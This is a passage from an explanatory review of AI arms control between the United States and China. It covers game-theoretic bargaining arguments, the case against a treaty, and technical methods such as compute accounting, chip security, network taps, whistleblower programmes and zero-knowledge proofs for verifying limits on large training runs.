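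Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their table gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the state that holds back. This looks like a mistake, because it would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. If those two numbers are swapped, holding back is the better choice when a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold would rise to one in two if racing alone were worth 9. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice even for a state that was certain its rival would hold back.

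The argument therefore depends on how much leaders want to win alone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one first, so it races despite the danger. Monitoring would change that decision only if it brought the estimated chance of China building one first below 10%.

They also argue that the benefits of a treaty would be so enormous that states would accept imperfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports this. If a decisive advantage raises W in the earlier example from 14 to 19, the detection rate required for a deal without inspections rises from 11% to 29%. If conflict would also be more destructive, so that the deal saves 6 instead of 3, the required rate falls to 9%. A more dangerous technology can make a deal easier or harder, depending on whether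 it adds more to the damage from conflict or to the reward for cheating.

Katzke and Futerman's weakest claim is that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian work and barely integrated into the economy. A very large data centre is visible from space, but companies also use such buildings to train and run commercial models. They suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from computers that run military AI. This would limit what inspectors could learn, but the states would have to agree to it before they built the data centres, or pay to move the work. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

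### The case against a deal with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

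Some writers consider meaningful verification nearly impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. The example is a good objection to limits on how people use models, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power whatever the model is for.

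Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing power isn't suited to inspections or ceilings, but their policy relies on controlling the chips that provide it. They admit that smugglers and cloud services have got around the existing controls. Export controls also depend on the United States keeping track of chips, and the same records would help it check an agreement.

The point about unequal openness is stronger. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States considered itself at a disadvantage in the Cold War because its society was easier to observe than the Soviet Union's. American AI companies publish a lot, and journalists and former employees reveal more. China would probably have to accept more intrusive inspections than the United States to give the same assurance, and it would have more secrets to lose. That makes an agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't follow that China would sign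 one only to cheat. Negotiators design a good agreement on the assumption that either side will cheat if it would benefit.

The United States might also refuse to give up a lead. Daley acknowledges that a state expecting a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. But with Chinese open models only months behind, American leaders can't safely assume that their lead will last. A duty to declare large training runs would restrict them less than a cap on capability, because they could keep developing more capable models.

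According to Dodge and Hochberg's history, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating the treaty's limits and still did too little to stop it. Better inspections can't solve that problem. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state will punish any cheating it detects. For an AI agreement, Daley proposes graduated penalties such as closer inspections or the loss of market access. The two governments would need to set these in advance and make them mild enough to use, because a threat of war over one undeclared training run would be hard to believe.

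## Technical methods for verifying AI agreements with limited disclosure

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts, and to test each resulting model for its ability to help make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Each state will want proof that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to prove compliance without disclosing them. The RAND working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

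### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Under the sample rule, a verifier, which could be the other state or an international body, would have to confirm that:

1. **Declared work was as described.** If China declares a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, it really did that run, and the model it submits for testing is the one the run produced.
2. **The test results are genuine.** The model took the agreed tests and got the scores China reports.
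3. **Known data centres did no other large runs.** The declarations account for nearly all the work their chips did.
4. **There are no hidden data centres** large enough to break the rule.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught. If the verifier had a 90% chance of detecting violations of the first three kinds but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its chance of catching a determined cheat would be about 10%, just below the 11% needed in the earlier bargaining example. Better checks on declared work wouldn't raise that chance of detection.

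### Accounting for a data centre's work

To check the third part, the verifier can estimate how much work the chips did in total and subtract what the operator has declared. This is called compute accounting. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that achieve 40% of that speed on average. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

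A declared run of 10²⁵ operations accounts for about a third of a total of 3.1 × 10²⁵. The operator has to explain the other 2.1 × 10²⁵, perhaps with records of smaller experiments and of models answering customers' questions. Without those records, the verifier can't rule out two more runs at the threshold.

The estimated total depends heavily on the 40% figure for chip speed. If the verifier knows only that the chips achieved between 35% and 45% of their top speed, the total could be from 2.7 to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The difference is nearly enough for another run at the threshold. In a data centre ten times as large, the same uncertainty would cover almost eight such runs. Compute accounting therefore works best when the threshold is high compared with the capacity of the data centres it covers.

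The verifier also has to check often enough. These 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so quarterly accounts might reveal an undeclared run two months after it ended. Daley points out that if a state has already trained and copied a forbidden model, discovering the run gives its rival information but no warning. He wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

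### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four parts by itself, so if one failed, the others might still catch a violation.

| Layer | What it records | Who analyses it | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of the models, data and code that the chips used | Software that both sides have approved, on protected chips | Everything except the verdict |
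| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers, usually a random sample | Computers that both sides have secured | The captured data, apart from agreed results |
| Analog sensors and partial re-running | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, plus samples of declared work | Computers that both sides have secured | Models, data and code, apart from agreed results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff reports of violations | The verifier | Matters outside an agreed scope and, if possible, the employee's name |
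| Staff interviews | Answers to agreed questions | The verifier's interviewers | Matters outside the agreed scope |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal | Each state's own agencies | Only what the agencies fail to find; they also protect their sources |

#### Security features in chips

Some chips have "secure boot", which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the job used and which model it produced. The verifier could then check the certificates with confidential computing, which also lets an evaluator test a company's model without seeing its weights.

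This layer gives the most direct view of what a chip does, but only if nobody has tampered with the chip. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own relevant security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. The United States and China would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

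Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips will be secure enough for an agreement between rivals.

#### Network taps

A tap is a separate device that copies data travelling along a cable. Analysts can compare this data with the data the declared work should have produced. A tap can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both states could examine and approve the design, then take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

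*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a gateway on every connection into or out of a data centre. The gateway would time-stamp the traffic and calculate a short digital fingerprint of it. Auditors would see only the fingerprints at first, but could later challenge the operator to send particular inputs again and check that the fingerprints matched. The gateway is only a schematic design, so engineers still have to build it and test whether it can keep up with a real data centre's traffic.

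A network tap at a data center's entrance misses work whose data stays inside the building. Monitoring all communication between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that is currently proprietary or packaged with the chips. Operators would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key, which could make the data easier to steal.

#### Sensors and re-running work

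Analog sensors measure chips from the outside. If a declared job took longer or used more power than it should have, the chips may also have been doing other work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit on how much hidden work a power record allows, but leaves open how well such measurements work against an operator trying to mislead the verifier.

Researchers have also built software that uses a chip's memory use and power consumption to distinguish AI training from other work, without reading the data on the chip. It is one of several 2026 projects described in *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a research institute that supports an international agreement to restrict AI training. Such software would be useful for spotting suspicious activity, but Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to settle any of the four parts. It can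 indicate that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the training is allowed.

Sensors mainly show how much work the chips did. To check what the work was, the verifier can repeat randomly chosen segments of a declared training run. If 1% of the segments don't match the declaration, repeating 300 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Rarer problems are easier to miss, as with the embedded evaluators' samples of company records.

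The re-running would happen in a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results, while the operator would control the room and restrict what left it. Baker and colleagues think specialists could do this with a small number of clusters. The sensors would take more work, because precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

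Re-running the same model can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add them. An operator could use this to explain away a result that didn't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if it knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The check then becomes pass or fail. According to MIRI, the verifier doesn't need identical hardware. This is good evidence that re-running can check how states use finished models, but the sample rule also requires checking training.

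*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper, proposes combining several of these methods in equipment that states could add to existing data centres. Network taps would collect the evidence, and each side would repeat the calculations on machines it trusts, so neither would have to trust a chip made by the other.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

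Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready of the six layers. Training a frontier model takes a lot of people. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Under a formal programme, employees could privately read parts of their employer's declaration and report anything false. Regular face-to-face meetings with the verifier would make it harder for their government to silence them. If everyone had to attend, an employee with something to report wouldn't stand out.

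Domestic laws such as SB 53 protect some employees who report to their own authorities. Under an arms control agreement, employees would be asked to report to a foreign or international body. Their government might treat such reports as espionage, so the agreement would have to define exactly what employees may reveal, and each state would have to protect those disclosures in its own law.

A verifier can look for inconsistencies in interviews even if nobody wants to confess. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by explicitly giving inspectors the right to interview facility staff, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

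Both methods could miss a project run by a few loyal people, which will become a bigger problem if AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove this behaviour, but they would then be another person who knew about the violation.

Experts disagree somewhat about how much verification should rely on employees. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for a state that closely watches its researchers. But these methods also help protect technical verification, because anyone who tampers with chips or sensors usually needs help from people who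 could report it.

#### National intelligence

States can collect intelligence without the other side's consent, and already do. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised "national technical means", such as satellites, and barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that AI research is harder to detect than the activities those treaties covered. Only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

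A small country could rely on the United States and China to monitor each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. But neither would want to reveal its sources, so other countries might have to judge an accusation without seeing the evidence.

### Finding hidden data centres

Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in this system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that facilities nobody tries to conceal are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. With active concealment, a verifier cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

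Even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would not detect a training run at a hidden facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same rate as the chips in the accounting example. At 40% of that speed, a hidden facility with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A run of that size is ten times the limit in the sample rule and equal to the threshold in SB 53.

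Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart therefore both want to track the chips as well as look for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record the chips as they leave the factory and then check random samples until the owners destroy the chips. Existing chips are harder to track, because inspectors would have to find out where their owners have already sent them.

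Tracking is also important because developers can spread training over many small sites. In a simulation from a paper that MIRI summarises, a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations with less than $4 billion of hardware, split into groups of chips too small to trigger existing or proposed monitoring. Most companies would find this unattractive, but a government could afford it. The paper's suggested remedies are chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

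### Physical access or new technology

Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification mechanisms under three goals, which overlap with Baker and colleagues' four parts:

| Goal | Possible methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | Smuggling, or theft of the secret key a chip uses to prove its location |
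| Show that known chips did no large training run | Compute accounting, re-running samples, or limits on data moving between groups of chips | Distributed training, and the need for computers that both sides trust |
| Show that a model's test results are genuine | Confidential computing, with a check that the tested model matches the trained or deployed one | Chip security, and tests that may not measure the danger |

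Baker and colleagues focus on methods that could protect secrets and withstand a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on the choice between giving inspectors access and relying on technology. States that want verification before the technology is ready can often use physical inspections instead. Inspectors could count chips immediately, but a government would have to let them in.

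One of the more practical ideas is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Suppose the outside link carries 10 megabytes a second. At four bytes for each word or part of a word, it could carry 2.5 million of them a second, which is plenty for answering questions. Distributed training, however, requires the groups to exchange updates to the model's weights, and a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take more than two days to send. Compression would shorten this, so the verifier would have to lower the limit as training methods improved. The verifier would need to inspect the connections but not the operator's code.

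#### Prototypes and pilots

Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They were more optimistic about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They recommended starting work early on this device, on computing centres that both sides trust, and on chips that can run models but not train them.

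A few components have already been tested. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, AISI used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing sensitive information. Developers have also released open-source software that produces a limited form of the signed certificates. These are useful steps, but a pilot between willing partners doesn't show that the equipment would resist a state trying to break it.

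*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares verifying AI agreements with nuclear safeguards. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are countable, expensive and made by few suppliers. But the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. AI agreements might have to rely on inspections and whistleblowers for several years while engineers test the other layers of verification.

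### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can reduce how much an operator has to reveal. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The operator combines the model's weights with a secret random number and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint.
2. It gives the verifier the fingerprint, from which nobody can practically work out the weights.
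3. When the time comes to test the model, the operator loads the weights and the random number into a secure computer.
4. The computer repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprint won't match.

A cryptographic commitment prevents the operator from submitting a safer model after learning which tests it must pass. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes commitments as part of a system for tracking nuclear weapons, so that a state could show it was within a limit while protecting sensitive details.

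A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when made. Auditing a random sample of records could address this under an AI agreement. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes an arrangement in which one computer fingerprints everything a data centre sends out but can do nothing else with it. A second computer, in a secure room, examines a small fraction of that output. It repeats the calculation, checks that the content complies with the treaty, and releases only a signed message with the result.

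#### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend learns that the balls have different colours but not which colour each one is.

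Modern versions replace the rounds of questions with mathematics. For an AI agreement, the procedure might be:

1. The operator commits to its model or its computing records.
2. Both sides agree on a precise statement, such as "the recorded runs add up to less than 10²⁵ operations".
3. The operator's computer uses the secret records to produce a proof.
4. The verifier runs a program to check the proof. If the statement is false, the operator has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

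*NanoZK* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to language models. The verifier sees an input, an output and a commitment to the weights, and learns only that some weights matching the commitment turn that input into that output. Such proofs still need a lot of development. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes repeating calculations for now and switching to zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable".

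#### What a proof can't settle

A proof covers only the statement that both sides wrote down, and "will not help a terrorist" is harder to express mathematically than "less than 10²⁵ operations". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the same problem with proofs about AI agents, since properties such as having no unsafe dependencies are too open-ended to encode easily.

The statement being proved can also reveal too much by itself. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one system fits the public statement, anyone who checks the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. In a less extreme case, a proof that a company trained a model on exactly 80,000 chips in 61 days could hide every weight and still reveal a lot to a rival about the company's capacity.

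A proof about declared work also cannot rule out undeclared work. The state could prove that its records satisfy the rule while leaving another data centre out of them. Someone would still have to count chips, measure their work and look for hidden sites.

The rule may also fail to reduce risk even if everyone follows it. Better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of operations. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run, by using more computing power when they answer. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips and methods improve, so no fixed limit will last indefinitely. They think verification can give states time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States would have to review the threshold regularly and perhaps add limits on how companies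 use finished models.

### How much the checks reveal

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. Whether this is realistic depends on which secrets they want to protect.

One way to measure a leak is to count bits, where one bit is the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which proposes privacy-preserving checks for banks, gives the example of publishing ten pass-or-fail results every quarter. After a year, an observer would have at most 40 bits, far too few to reconstruct even a small model. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads confidential files inside a secure processor and answers only true-or-false questions, leaking at most about 80 bits per session.

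An AI auditor could check things that are hard to state mathematically, such as whether a company's code follows its safety policy. But the two sides would have to trust the auditor's judgment. A language model can misinterpret a file, and the signature on its answer proves only which program produced it.

Limiting the number of bits disclosed also does little to protect small secrets. Suppose a state wants to hide how many chips it has available for military work. If the verifier can choose its own questions, it can ask whether the number is above 50,000, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers would shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The operator therefore needs to approve the questions as well as limit their number.

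Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can confirm that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else. He cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks. He doesn't report how large the leaks were, and he cautions that the tasks were narrow and that the experiments didn't establish that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

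Such a leak could be measured by how much the verifier's reports improve a rival's guesses. Suppose a company is using one of 16 training methods. A rival who knows nothing has a one-in-16 chance of guessing which. If the rival can guess correctly one time in four after seeing the reports, its chance of success has quadrupled, a leak of two bits by one common measure. Researchers could repeat this test with a year's reports, and again after adding satellite images and job advertisements, which would be closer to what an intelligence agency could do.

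For the joint testing that Daley recommends, the two governments could use invented workloads and avoid exposing a real model.

### Preventing abuse of the monitoring system

Equipment used to verify an agreement could also help a government spy on people. A network tap in a commercial data centre might copy company documents, medical questions and private conversations with chatbots. Interviews and whistleblower meetings could give a foreign government a chance to recruit spies.

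Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards. Monitoring would apply only to computing that used thousands of chips, exempting personal computers and most small companies. Taps and sensors would have simple, public designs and no internet connection, and the inspected state would physically limit how much data could leave. Verifiers could question staff only about agreed subjects.

A monitoring system limited to large-scale computing could miss misuse by small groups, because a dangerous model may need few chips to run once it has been trained. Extending the system to every small computer would catch more of this misuse but would also put far more people under surveillance.

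#### Chips that someone else can switch off

Chips could enforce an agreement by shutting down unless their licences were regularly renewed. This would make hidden data centres much less useful, because their chips would eventually stop working. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power. After losing access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, even American allies would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could disable.

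Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The inspected state could instead issue its own licences, using a small number of special chips whose communications the verifier could monitor. The verifier would know which chips were running but couldn't turn them off. This seems much easier for a rival to accept, though the other states would have to enforce the agreement by diplomatic or economic means.

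#### False alarms

A sensor fault can look like a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the June working paper, warns that cheating becomes safer if states excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement collapses if they treat every malfunction as cheating. The paper recommends testing the equipment to find common false alarms, then agreeing on steps for investigating any other anomalies.

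Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask the inspected state for clarification. The verifier could then conduct a focused investigation, request more intrusive checks at one site or, if doubts remained, demand that the site temporarily pause its work. The inspected state would reveal more only when there was a specific reason.

A company might also break the agreement without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they should be able to detect. A government that promptly reported a company could more credibly claim that it wasn't involved. Other states could reasonably hold a government responsible if it had clear evidence and didn't report it.

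These guardrails mainly protect states and companies from one another. A government could still use the monitoring equipment against its own citizens, with the other government's consent or indifference. The agreement could reduce this danger by barring police and intelligence agencies from using captured data for other purposes and requiring that the data be deleted after each check. Independent courts or inspectors would need access to the system to enforce those limits, and some of the states whose participation matters most may refuse that access.
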